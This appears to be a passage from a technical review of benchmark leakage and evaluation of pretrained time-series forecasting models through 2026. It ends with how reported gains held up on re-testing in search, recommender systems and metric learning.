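Researchers often rescale a series to run from 0 to 1 before training. The shop in the earlier example sold 100, 112, 109, 118, 121 and 125 in six successive years, and the forecaster knows only the first four figures. Scaling with only those four turns the year 4 figure into 1. Scaling with all six turns it into (118 − 100)/(125 − 100) = 0.72.

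When a series is scaled over its full length, including the test period, its highest value becomes 1. If the values in the training period never exceed 0.72, the peak must be in the test period. A network trained on many such series can learn this rule. In this example, a forecast of 1 converts back to 125, the exact sales in year 6.

The fix is easy, since the researcher only has to calculate the scale from the training period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. They calculated the scale for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2015 to 2019 prices and applied it to their test year, 2020.

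### Choosing a model by its test score

Suppose a team trains ten versions of a network, each with a true error of 10%. By luck, their test errors range from 9.5% to 10.5%. The team publishes the version that scored 9.5%, which looks 5% better than a baseline with an error of 10%. On new data, its error goes back to 10%, the same as the baseline's.

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers of pretrained models can pick a model by its test scores when the test data are public, but it doesn't measure the effect. In the M5 competition, 62% more teams would have beaten exponential smoothing if their submissions had been picked in hindsight, which gives some idea of the effect's size. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a model on validation data and running the test once, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

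### Training on the test series

Developers of pretrained forecasting models train them on large collections of public data and also test them on public data. They call a test "zero-shot" if the model never trained on the series it has to forecast. If a model trained on a city's electricity demand for April 2015 and is then tested on that month, a good score may come partly from numbers stored in its weights.

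Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models that had appeared at leading machine-learning venues by January 2026. They found 401 datasets and recorded how each team had used each one. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had not been used to train any of the models.

Overlap creates a risk of inflated scores, but a score on a dataset from the other 94% may be inflated a lot, slightly or not at all. The count is also strict, because comparing two models requires only datasets that neither of them trained on, and there are more of those. The 94% also includes datasets where a team trained on the early part and tested on the later part, which is an ordinary, fair test for that model. Meyer and colleagues concede that researchers have so far shown a significant effect only in isolated cases.

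#### Renamed and altered copies

Many overlaps are accidental, because people copy datasets from one collection to another and change them on the way. Data on American solar power show how this happens:

| Where the data appear | What they contain | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of Chronos, a pretrained model | All US states, every 5 minutes and hourly | Training |
| Monash archive, a public collection of series | Alabama only, every 10 minutes and weekly | Training of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
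| GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for pretrained models | Alabama only, every 10 minutes, hourly, daily and weekly | Testing |

The three versions originally came from the same provider but differ in size and frequency. GIFT-Eval took its version from the files of an older neural network, LSTNet. Two later models, TiRex and Toto, leave out the solar data as a precaution because their developers noticed the problem. Sundial is another pretrained model, and its developers say they removed overlaps but don't list them.

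Even more teams have used the Australian Electricity Demand dataset. The Lag-Llama and Timer teams pretrained on it, the Moirai team trained on one part and tested on another, and the Chronos and TimesFM teams used it as an unseen test. Comparing all five models on this dataset would mix models that had trained on it with models that hadn't. The Monash archive also holds a dataset called Elecdemand, which is a subset of the same data with every value divided by 1,000, so neither the name nor the numbers match.

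Datasets with similar names can also contain different data. Two collections each have a dataset of New York car rides from 2015 that cites the same source, but one contains Uber's rides and the other Lyft's.

Researchers disagree about whether the same data at a different frequency counts as an overlap. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) don't count it in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, but Meyer and colleagues do. The case for counting it seems stronger, because someone who knows a month's daily solar output knows which days were sunny, and that is a large part of what an hourly forecast for the month needs.

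#### The GIFT-Eval ablation

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled test of this route in *GIFT-Eval*. The original Moirai's training data included some of GIFT-Eval's test datasets, and they trained a new Moirai on data without the overlap. Meyer and colleagues put the overlap at only 0.1%.

On five-minute traffic readings from Seattle, the leaked model did better at every size and horizon. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a share of the actual value, with the leaked model first. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times as long as the short one.

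| Size of model | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.84 against 0.87 | 0.75 against 0.77 | 0.70 against 0.75 |
| Base | 0.67 against 0.84 | 0.42 against 0.83 | 0.50 against 0.78 |
| Large | 0.66 against 0.83 | 0.33 against 0.85 | 0.46 against 0.81 |

At the medium horizon, the leak cut the large model's error by 61% and the small model's by 3%. This fits the idea that a larger model can store more of its training data.

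The leaked model did no better on several other datasets. On daily restaurant visits the two models performed about equally, and on the daily version of M-DENSE, another traffic dataset, the leaked base model had an error of 0.78 against 0.55 for the clean one. Apart from the leak, the original Moirai also trained on a different collection of data, which may explain some of the gap in either direction.

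Meyer and colleagues averaged these results and found that the models trained with the leak had lower error, by 8 percentage points at short horizons and 29 at long ones. But they averaged only the four datasets that had results at all three horizons. Across all nine datasets with short-horizon results, the gap is about 3 points. A third of the total gap at long horizons comes from the large model on the hourly version of M-DENSE, where its error was 0.49 with the leak and 1.69 without it. The ablation shows that leakage can more than halve a reported error, but it doesn't support a standard correction for other scores.

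Another team's benchmark, a less controlled case, included three datasets that some of the tested models had already trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that those models' errors on these datasets were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without the leak. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model led by at most 14%. An error cannot be 184% lower, so Meyer and colleagues probably divided the difference by the smaller error, which would make the true reductions about 32% to 65%.

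### Training on other series from the same period

A model can also score better on a test if it trains on other series from the same dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained two models on data from buses, trains and roads, leaving out the metro's passenger numbers. The first model's training data stopped before the metro's test period, and the second's ran to the end of it. The average error on the metro was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, which is 43% lower.

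Someone forecasting next month's bus ridership doesn't have next month's figures, but a model pretrained on data up to 2024 and tested on 2024 may have been trained on the values it must predict for thousands of series.

In the Madrid case, nearly all the training series moved with the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tried another in which the useful data were a tiny share of the total. They trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. The indices ended in December 2019 for one version and ran through December 2020, including the COVID-19 crash, for the other. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500 in 2020, which was in neither training set.

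Up to 1 May 2020, the version trained without the crash data missed by an average of 217 points, and the version trained with it missed by 190, which is 12% lower. After that date, both missed by about 108. The crash data made up only about 1,600 of 205,000 training values. Meyer and colleagues call the result unambiguous, which is a bit strong, because the version with the crash data did worse in two of the ten random starts and the experiment covers only one shock and one index. They suspect that large commercial models are more exposed, since their training data contain more related series, but they say the size of this leak in real pretrained models is still largely unknown.

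### Why leaks are harder to find in numbers than in text

To check whether a language model was trained on a test question, one can search its training text for the question's wording, because a long sentence rarely occurs twice by chance. This kind of search works much less well for time series, because dividing a series by 1,000, averaging it by the hour or starting it a week later changes the values or their positions but leaves the pattern intact.

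A suspiciously low error doesn't prove there is a leak either. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast without one. Another method from language-model research is to train extra models with and without the suspect data and compare them, but pretraining a large forecaster repeatedly takes too much compute.

Li and colleagues train the suspect model a little further on the test dataset and record how quickly its error falls and how far its weights move. If the error falls fast while the weights hardly change, the model may have trained on the data before. Easy datasets produce the same pattern, so the researchers compare the result with four reference models that were not pretrained on time series, including one trained only on photographs.

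Li and colleagues' best version was right 60% of the time, averaged over leaked and clean datasets, where guessing gets 50%. Methods borrowed from language-model research did about as well as guessing. The answers they checked against come from developers' own documentation, so some may be wrong.

The detector also labeled 97% of the results clean on 50 datasets that other researchers had collected after the models came out. This is weak evidence that it works, because Li and colleagues had set it to avoid flagging clean results, and a detector that labeled every result clean would have scored 100%. Research on tabular data is just as new, and *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces the first method in that area for testing whether a whole dataset was in a model's training data.

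### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to ask developers to declare overlaps. Shchur and colleagues ask everyone who submits a pretrained model to fev-bench to state which of the benchmark's datasets the model trained on. They then replace the model's score on those tasks with the score of Chronos-Bolt, a model with no declared overlap. Dropping the tasks for that model alone would leave models scored on different sets of tasks, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. But developers can only declare overlaps they know about, and the solar data show that an honest team can easily miss a copy. To help developers avoid overlap, Aksu and colleagues published about 230 billion data points that they can train on without using GIFT-Eval's test data. Developers who train only on this collection give up other useful data, and Meyer and colleagues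 think nobody could enforce a rule requiring them to do so.

Withholding test data, as Kaggle does, prevents teams from training directly on the answers. Organisers have to limit submissions, because a team that could submit thousands of times would be choosing its model by test score. Shchur and colleagues add that researchers don't get the errors for each series, so they can't see where their model fails. Withholding test data also doesn't prevent leaks from related series in the training data that cover the same period.

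A date cut-off deals with that problem too. Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on data from after the latest date in any compared model's training data. But test data become unusable as newer models join the comparison. If nine models trained on data up to 2024 and a tenth on data up to June 2026, a test on 2025 is no longer valid for comparing all ten. Yearly series gain only one new value a year, so collecting enough test data for them would take a long time. The rule also requires developers to disclose the latest date in their training data. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends a cut-off for each model and warns against relying on sources that nobody has used yet, since the next version of a model may train on them.

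Live tests require a forecast before the outcome exists, which rules out every leak about the outcome. In *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform from Meyer's group, a model receives the last 1,000 values of a series and has to submit its forecast before the next measurement arrives, which leaves about 14 minutes for data recorded every 15 minutes. Organisers have to collect data constantly and store each version, because providers correct their figures later. The platform's first series all come from the energy sector, and its forecasts reach only one or three days ahead. Garza and colleagues run a live test on activity from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with forecasts reaching at most a month ahead.

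Live tests take longer to score when the forecast horizon is longer. A developer who wants to compare twenty designs needs scores within hours, so Shchur and colleagues see live tests as a complement to public benchmarks.

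## Testing pretrained forecasting models on data they cannot have seen

Pretrained forecasting models now beat classical methods on most public benchmarks, but nearly all of those benchmarks use old data that the models may have trained on. In 2026, several teams tested the models on data recorded after the models' release. The models still beat classical methods on web traffic, weather and air quality, but not on exchange rates or Danish electricity data.

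### How a model forecasts a series without retraining

Forecasting with ARIMA or exponential smoothing starts with estimating parameters from the series being forecast. A pretrained model skips this step because its developers have already set its weights by training it to predict what came next in stretches of a huge number of series. A forecaster then supplies only the recent past of the new series, much as a user gives a language model a prompt.

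Most of these models work in roughly the same way. The program rescales the recent values, so that a shop's sales and a country's power demand are on a similar scale, and cuts them into short pieces. With pieces of 32 values, twelve weeks of hourly readings become 63 pieces. The network compares the pieces, which lets it pick up patterns such as a peak every weekday morning, and produces several numbers for each future step, usually quantiles. The outcome should stay below the 0.9 quantile nine times out of ten, and the 0.5 quantile can serve as the point forecast. Finally, the program converts the forecasts back to the original scale.

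The models vary a lot in size. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) list 200 million weights for Google's TimesFM 2.5, 120 million for Amazon's Chronos-2, 35 million for TiRex (a recurrent network) and 11 million for Salesforce's Moirai 2.0. Datadog's Toto has 151 million and generates sample forecasts instead of predicting quantiles directly.

### The makers' case

Using one pretrained model for thousands of products is more convenient than fitting a method to each. If the model is also more accurate, there is little reason to fit separate methods.

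The best evidence of accuracy from the makers of pretrained models is fev-bench, which Shchur and colleagues built mostly while working at Amazon. It has 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets in seven fields, including energy, retail, cloud computing and health. Researchers had rarely or never used 40 of these datasets to test pretrained models. In 46 tasks, the models can also use outside information such as prices, promotions or weather. Most tasks test forecasts from several start dates, up to 20 for the smallest datasets.

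Shchur and colleagues summarize the results mainly with a skill score. For each task, they divide a method's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier. They then subtract the geometric mean of the 100 ratios from 1. If a method had half the naive error on one task and twice the naive error on another, its skill over the two tasks would be zero. The table shows skill on MASE, which measures the error of point forecasts, and on a quantile score, which also measures how well a method estimates uncertainty.

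| Method | Type | Skill, point forecasts | Skill, quantiles | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained | 30.2% | 42.2% | 1.9 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| Toto 1.0 | Pretrained | 28.2% | 40.8% | 22.3 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Pretrained | 27.2% | 39.3% | 0.4 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees trained for each task | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
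| TFT | Deep network trained for each task | 20.5% | 32.2% | 828.8 |
| SCUM | Classical ensemble | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

By these figures, Chronos-2's point error was about 23% lower than the classical ensemble's and 15% lower than the boosted trees'. Its lead over the other models was too large to be due to chance, but the results did not show whether TiRex or TimesFM 2.5 was more accurate.

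Shchur and colleagues also checked whether leaks could explain the ranking. They left out Moirai 2.0, whose declared overlaps with training data covered 28 tasks, and dropped the ten tasks on which the developer of any other model had declared an overlap. The ranking of the remaining models stayed the same, and Chronos-2's quantile skill fell only from 47.3% to 47.0%. Declared overlaps therefore don't explain the result, though undeclared ones still could.

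The classical methods also ran under handicaps. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them only the last 1,000 values and no cycle longer than 200 steps. The methods therefore could not use the daily cycle on the 13 tasks with readings every minute or every five minutes, where a day lasts 1,440 or 288 steps. The ensemble ran out of time on four tasks and received the seasonal naive score there. It also ignores outside information, which improved Chronos-2's quantile skill from 40.9% to 47.0% on the 42 tasks where that information changes over time. These handicaps probably don't account for the whole 23% lead, but a fairer comparison would shrink it.

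Qiao and colleagues tried to avoid old data by building the TIME benchmark from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had seldom or never used. Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex again ranked highest among the 12 pretrained models tested, and newer versions beat their predecessors. The researchers take this as a sign of real progress, since a model that had merely adapted to the old benchmarks shouldn't improve on new data. The argument is fair, but their only baseline was seasonal naive, so the results don't show whether the models beat Theta. Qiao and colleagues also warn that a nearly flat forecast can score well. In one of their examples, TimesFM 2.5 got a good MASE of 0.662 while missing the spikes in the series.

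### Two 2025 tests that favoured smaller methods

*A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* examines cross-frequency training, in which one model learns from series recorded at different intervals, such as hourly and yearly. The researchers trained their own networks only on private and synthetic data, to keep test series out of the training data. They then compared these networks and existing pretrained models with classical methods on 15 datasets from forecasting competitions. Classical methods and their ensembles beat the existing pretrained models by more than 20% on MASE and by more than 8.2% on a score for probability forecasts. Training on synthetic data improved one pretrained model by 7%.

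The classical ensemble in this test was SCUM, which trailed badly on fev-bench. The data probably explain much of the difference between its results on the two benchmarks. The 15 datasets here include M1 and M3, which consist mostly of short monthly, quarterly and yearly series, whereas only 17 of fev-bench's 100 tasks use such data. Results varied even within M3. On the monthly series, SCUM had an error of 0.721, against 0.709 for TimesFM and 0.936 for Moirai. On the quarterly series, its error of 0.821 was lower than those of TimesFM (0.882) and Chronos-Bolt (0.879). The test came out a month before Chronos-2, so it did not include the model that led fev-bench.

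In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller test on private data, using their own recordings of one home's daily electricity use in 2023 and 2024. They trained TimesFM further on these data and compared it with SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 weights that they trained from scratch. In forecasts of 128 days from 128 days of history, TimesFM's average error was 4.49 and SAMFormer's was 4.28, about 5% lower.

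The paper concludes that a small specialised network can do better than a huge pretrained one. But it also reports a score of 3.78 for TiRex, a pretrained model, with the same history and horizon and no extra training. If both scores cover the same days, TiRex beat SAMFormer by 12%. The test covers one home and has no classical baseline, so it is weak evidence either way.

### Data published after the models' release

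In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) made forecasts from 1 January 2026 with 13 methods and scored them against the data that followed. Four methods were classical, three were trained on each dataset (N-BEATS, an LSTM and boosted trees), and six were pretrained. The data came from continuously updated public sources, and the forecast horizons were 48 hours, 14 days, 13 weeks or 8 months. The table gives the MASE of the best method of each type.

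| Data | Series | Classical | Trained on the data | Pretrained | Pretrained error against classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 | 26% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 | 28% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 | 17% lower |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 | 12% lower |
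| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 13% lower |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 | 11% higher |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 | No clear difference |

Pretrained models clearly won on five of the seven groups. Theta came first on electricity, though its lead over the best pretrained models could have been due to chance. On exchange rates, the test showed no difference between any of the 13 methods, including seasonal naive.

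Picking the best of six pretrained models after seeing the scores slightly favors them, but Chronos-2 alone beat the best classical method by 12% to 26% on the same five groups.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six models came out before 2026. If TimesFM 3.0, the newest, came out later than that, excluding it would only lower the largest gain from 28% to 27%.

The choice of baseline matters more. The classical baselines did not include an ensemble, which is usually the strongest classical entry. They also ran without a yearly cycle on the weekly series, because searching for one took too much memory. The pretrained models' lead over N-BEATS trained on the same data was much smaller, at 5% on weather and 1% on air quality, so the main benefit of a pretrained model for those two groups is that users don't have to train it.

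#### Why the gains differ between datasets

Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected the pretrained models to do best on series with a certain structure, such as strong seasonality. They measured seasonality and randomness in each group, but neither measure explained the differences in gains. The Wikipedia series had the largest gains despite having almost no measurable seasonality. Exchange rates were as random as the Wikipedia series but had no gain.

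They suspect that TimesFM does better on Wikipedia because it was trained mostly on page views. Its training data run to late 2023, so they include no page views from 2026, but the model has learned very well how page views behave. Across all the series, the TimesFM models ranked ahead of the Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places elsewhere.

This is suggestive, but the effect is small, as they acknowledge. Chronos-2 also beat the best classical method by 21% on daily page views, so TimesFM's particular training data can't be the main reason for the gains there. Still, a test on new dates only rules out memorised values. Researchers can't test how a model performs on an unfamiliar kind of data without knowing what it was trained on, and most developers disclose that only in summary.

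#### Forecast ranges that are too narrow

Averaged over the seven groups, every pretrained model's 80% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time, with Moirai 2.0 the lowest at 71%. Theta's ranges were too wide and contained the outcome 89% of the time. A warehouse manager who set safety stock from Moirai's range would run out more often than planned, even if its point forecasts were better than Theta's. The pretrained models still had better quantile scores than the classical methods on most groups, because their ranges were much narrower and their central forecasts were closer to the outcome.

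### Search trends before and after a cut-off

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, by researchers at Google and Georgia Tech, introduces TimesX, a benchmark that pairs 190 real series with text about related events. The paper uses 120 of these series, on Google searches, to examine what happens when the test period moves past a model's training data. It splits the test at June 2024, the knowledge cut-off of two language models, and keeps everything else the same.

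| Model | Type | MASE before June 2024 | MASE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained forecaster | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Pretrained forecaster | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' errors rose by about 15% and 12% after the cut-off, while the forecasting models' errors rose by less than 2%. The later period was therefore hardly more difficult to forecast, and the language models had probably benefited from knowing what happened in the earlier one. Gemini was 9% better than TimesFM 2.5 before the cut-off and 4% worse after it.

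According to the developers' descriptions, neither forecasting model had trained on these series in either period. Their scores stayed steady, as expected without a leak, but this can't show how much a leak would have helped. The comparison also has no classical baseline, and Google makes both TimesFM and Gemini.

The ranking of models reversed in a similar way between synthetic and real data. Gemini was far ahead of TimesFM 2.5 on an older benchmark with text that people wrote specially for each task, but TimesFM 2.5 was slightly better on TimesX, where the text describes real events.

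### Live benchmarks

When researchers make forecasts after the outcomes are public, they can still rerun a test until they like the result. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones, following a plan registered in advance. A program also issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after the forecast period begins, while most of the outcomes are still unknown.

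Three live benchmarks have published first results. On GitHub activity up to 12 February 2026, Garza and colleagues found the four pretrained models in the top four places. The median ratio of a model's error to the error from always forecasting zero was 0.61 for TimesFM 2.5, 1.27 for seasonal naive, 1.52 for Theta and 3.16 for ARIMA. The classical methods did worse than always forecasting zero, so they were a poor fit for series with long quiet spells and sudden bursts, and beating them there is weaker evidence than it seems. The hourly part of the test had also been running for only a few days.

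The first results of *TS-Arena* come from a replay of 2025 on 186 energy series, which each model joined only after its release date. TiRex had the lowest MASE, 0.682, which is 30% below the 0.975 of the seasonal naive forecast. But models joined at different times, so their average errors cover different months. Chronos-2 took part in 1,488 rounds and TiRex in 3,319. The only baselines were naive forecasts and simple averages.

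*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pretrained models with four classical methods on ten live datasets, including weather, river flow, cryptocurrency prices and web traffic, over about a month in mid-2026. The pretrained models did better overall, but their ranking depended heavily on the measure. TimesFM 2.5 came first on point forecasts, with an average rank of 3.3 out of 12. Moirai 2.0 came first on probability forecasts, where TimesFM 2.5 had an average rank of 9.2, behind ARIMA at 8.7. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 lead the older benchmarks on probability forecasts, and Wen and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks do not show how well models cope with change.

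That conclusion seems premature. In the tests by Garza and colleagues and by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, TimesFM was among the best at probability forecasts of new data. In Wen and colleagues' own weekly rankings, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS each rank first in some weeks on the same measure, which is hard to reconcile with the monthly result. An error in how the benchmark converts each model's output into a common format could produce this pattern, though nobody has shown that such an error occurred.

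TempusBench is not live in this sense, because it relies on existing datasets that researchers have rarely tested on.

### Where the models stand at the end of 2026

In August 2026, a few weeks before Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results, Hyndman said there was "not yet a demonstrated shift in how accurate forecasts are in general". He advised firms to run their own tests on their own data, using several start dates, and to consider hosting costs, delays and dependence on a vendor.

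His claim still holds "in general", but the September results are a fair demonstration for some kinds of data. His point about cost is also a little weaker, because in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's timings Chronos-2 took 0.02 seconds per series, compared with 0.04 for Theta and 3.8 for ARIMA. Hosting costs and vendor dependence remain concerns.

The newest models have improved only slightly on older ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares them on eight types of series from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark made of older public data. At short horizons, TimesFM 3.0 had errors 0% to 8% below those of Chronos-2, a year-old model, and about 3% below on average. Toto 2.0 was nearly as accurate as TimesFM 3.0 and had the lowest errors on two of the eight types.

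The evidence differs a lot by kind of data:

- Web traffic and other online activity: this is where pretrained models have their clearest win on unseen data, with errors 17% to 28% below the best classical method on page views.
- Weather and air quality: they beat classical methods by about 12%, but barely beat a network trained on the same data.
- Electricity: the evidence conflicts. On the Danish data, Chronos-2 was 20% better than seasonal naive and still behind Theta, so the 30% lead over seasonal naive in *TS-Arena* doesn't show that TiRex would beat Theta.
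- Short monthly, quarterly and yearly business series: classical ensembles were ahead in 2025, and nobody in these studies has tested the newer models on such series with data from after their release.
- Retail sales with prices and promotions: fev-bench favours Chronos-2, which can use that information, but none of the post-release tests covers retail.
- Cloud computing: Moghadasi and Ghaderi cite a 2025 test by Toner and colleagues in which seasonal naive beat every pretrained model at every horizon, whereas the pretrained models lead on fev-bench, where a fifth of the datasets come from this field.
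- Exchange rates and share prices: there is no sign of a gain on exchange rates, and the best teams in M6 found almost none on shares.

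## How many reported gains survived re-testing in other fields

Researchers in several other fields have also re-tested published gains against stronger baselines. Few gains survived in search engines, recommender systems, image matching, fluid simulation and civil-war prediction. The main gains in protein folding, weather forecasting and image classification survived.

The table lists the best-known re-tests. Each used its own definition of survival, which the fourth column states.

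| Field | Year of re-test | Published gains examined | How many survived | What removed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 2009 | 108 papers | 3 beat the best entry in the original competition | Weak baselines |
| Search engines | 2019 | 109 papers | 6 beat the best entry from 2004 | Weak baselines |
| Neural search models | 2019 | 5 models | 1 improved a strong baseline | Gains that a strong baseline already had |
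| Recommender systems | 2019 | 18 papers, 7 runnable | 1, but not consistently against a tuned linear method | Missing code, untuned simple methods |
| Recommender systems, larger study | 2021 | 26 papers, 12 runnable | 1, on one dataset | The same |
| Recommenders that infer a user's intent | 2025 | 13 papers, 5 runnable | 0 | Missing code, untuned baselines |
| Metric learning (image matching) | 2020 | 12 methods | 1 beat the 2006 method on all three datasets | Unequal networks, badly run baselines |
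| Fluid equations | 2024 | 10 papers re-run, out of 76 | 3, by smaller margins | Slow or needlessly precise baselines |
| Civil-war prediction | 2022 | 4 papers | 0 | Leaks |
| Protein structure | 2020 | 1 method | 1 | – |
| Image classification | 2019 | Models for two datasets | Ranking held, scores fell | – |
| Kaggle contests | 2019 | 112 contests | Little overfitting | – |

### Search engines

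The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) does for search engines roughly what the M competitions do for forecasting. The organisers give each team a collection of documents and a set of queries, the teams submit ranked lists, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. The data then become public, and researchers use them for years to test new ideas.

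*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) reviewed a decade of those tests and found little evidence that search had improved overall, although dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from two leading conferences, 90 of them about the quality of search results. On the main search task, only three papers contained a score above that of the best original TREC entry, even though every later researcher could see the answers and the TREC teams could not. Terrier, a free search program, also beat all but four of the results that researchers had published on one collection since its release in 2005.

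A field can make no progress even if every paper in it reports a true gain. Suppose one researcher raises a weak search system's score from 0.20 to 0.22 by adding related words to each query, and another gets the same gain by rewarding documents in which the query words appear close together. If both methods help the system find the same missed documents, using them together may still give only 0.22, and a system that already scores 0.25 may gain nothing from either.

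Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested whether newer techniques that improved weak baselines also improved strong ones. A significant improvement over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of improvement over a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse. Testing against several weak baselines didn't help much.

But Kharazmi and colleagues also found that people had read the 2009 study against an unfair baseline, which made progress look smaller than it was. The best TREC entries had often used a long description of what the searcher wanted, while many later papers used only a query of a few words. When the team compared only results from short queries, researchers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results beat it.

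A decade later, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise on a single TREC collection from 2004. Of 109 papers, 36 used a baseline below the median 2004 entry, and 65 reported a best result below that of a free toolkit with default settings. Only six beat the top 2004 entry. The highest score came from a non-neural method in 2009.

Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a well-tuned classical system that scored 0.3033. Four changed the score by between −1.3% and +0.6%. The fifth, DRMM, raised it to 0.3152, a significant gain of 3.9%. DRMM's inventors had reported a gain of 9.4%, from 0.255 to 0.279, so a bit under half of it survived. The five models came from a shared software library, and Yang and colleagues concede that their findings apply only to those versions.

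### Recommender systems

A recommender system picks a short list of items, such as films or books, that a user is likely to want. The classic approach, nearest neighbours, finds users with similar histories and suggests what they chose. From about 2015, papers on deep-learning recommenders began to displace other work at the leading conferences.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on deep learning methods for recommendation from four conference series. They asked for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and could run seven of the methods. They tuned several simple methods for 35 rounds each and compared them with the seven on the original data, using the original scoring. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

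One of the worst cases was a neural method tested on Epinions, a set of product reviews. The method put the right item in its top five for 42% of users. A list of the five most popular items, the same for every user, did so for 54%. The original paper did not include this comparison.

The critics tuned the old methods but not the new ones. I don't think this biased the comparison much, because they ran each neural method with the settings that its inventors had reported as best on the same data. The 11 methods that would not run are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how they compare with simple ones.

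Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues expanded the study to 26 papers and 12 runnable methods in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019, published in 2021). Nearest neighbours and similarly old methods beat eight of the 12. Once the comparison included established linear models, only one neural method was clearly ahead, and only on one dataset. Two of the strongest simple methods, which take short random walks between users and items, had appeared at leading conferences years earlier, but hardly anyone used them as baselines.

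The same problems recurred despite plenty of warning. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined 13 recent papers on systems that try to infer why a user is shopping or browsing. Five had code that ran, about the same share as in 2019, and at least one traditional method consistently beat each of the five.

Shehzad and colleagues found familiar causes. Two of the original papers fixed an important setting, the number of values that describe each user and item, at 64 for some or all of the baselines. One called this "a fair comparison", but the best value differs between methods, as the best input length does in long-horizon forecasting. In the same paper's music dataset, data leaked between the training and test sets for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

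The situation has improved somewhat since 2019. The field's main conference opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020, and *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that this work has made papers more transparent and better documented, but that the studies rely on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and test procedures.

### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, which is useful for face recognition and for finding a product from a photo. The methods differ mainly in the loss, the formula that penalises the network for placing images badly. By 2019, many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

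Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several reasons to doubt those claims:

- One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger network than its rivals. Before any metric learning, that network already found a matching bird photo 48.7% of the time, against 41.1% for the rivals' network.
- Most papers had no validation data. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the best one.
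- Many papers copied the contrastive loss's score from earlier papers. Some of those scores seem to go back to a 2016 version that used only a tiny fraction of the image pairs available at each step.

They then trained all the methods on the same network, tuned each one for 50 rounds without using the test data, and averaged ten training runs. Performance was almost flat across the methods from 2006 to 2019. The table compares the contrastive loss with the best newer method on each dataset, using a measure of how well the network ranks matching images.

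| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 26.53 | 26.70 | 0.6% |
| Cars | 24.89 | 28.07 | 13% |
| Products | 44.39 | 47.41 | 7% |

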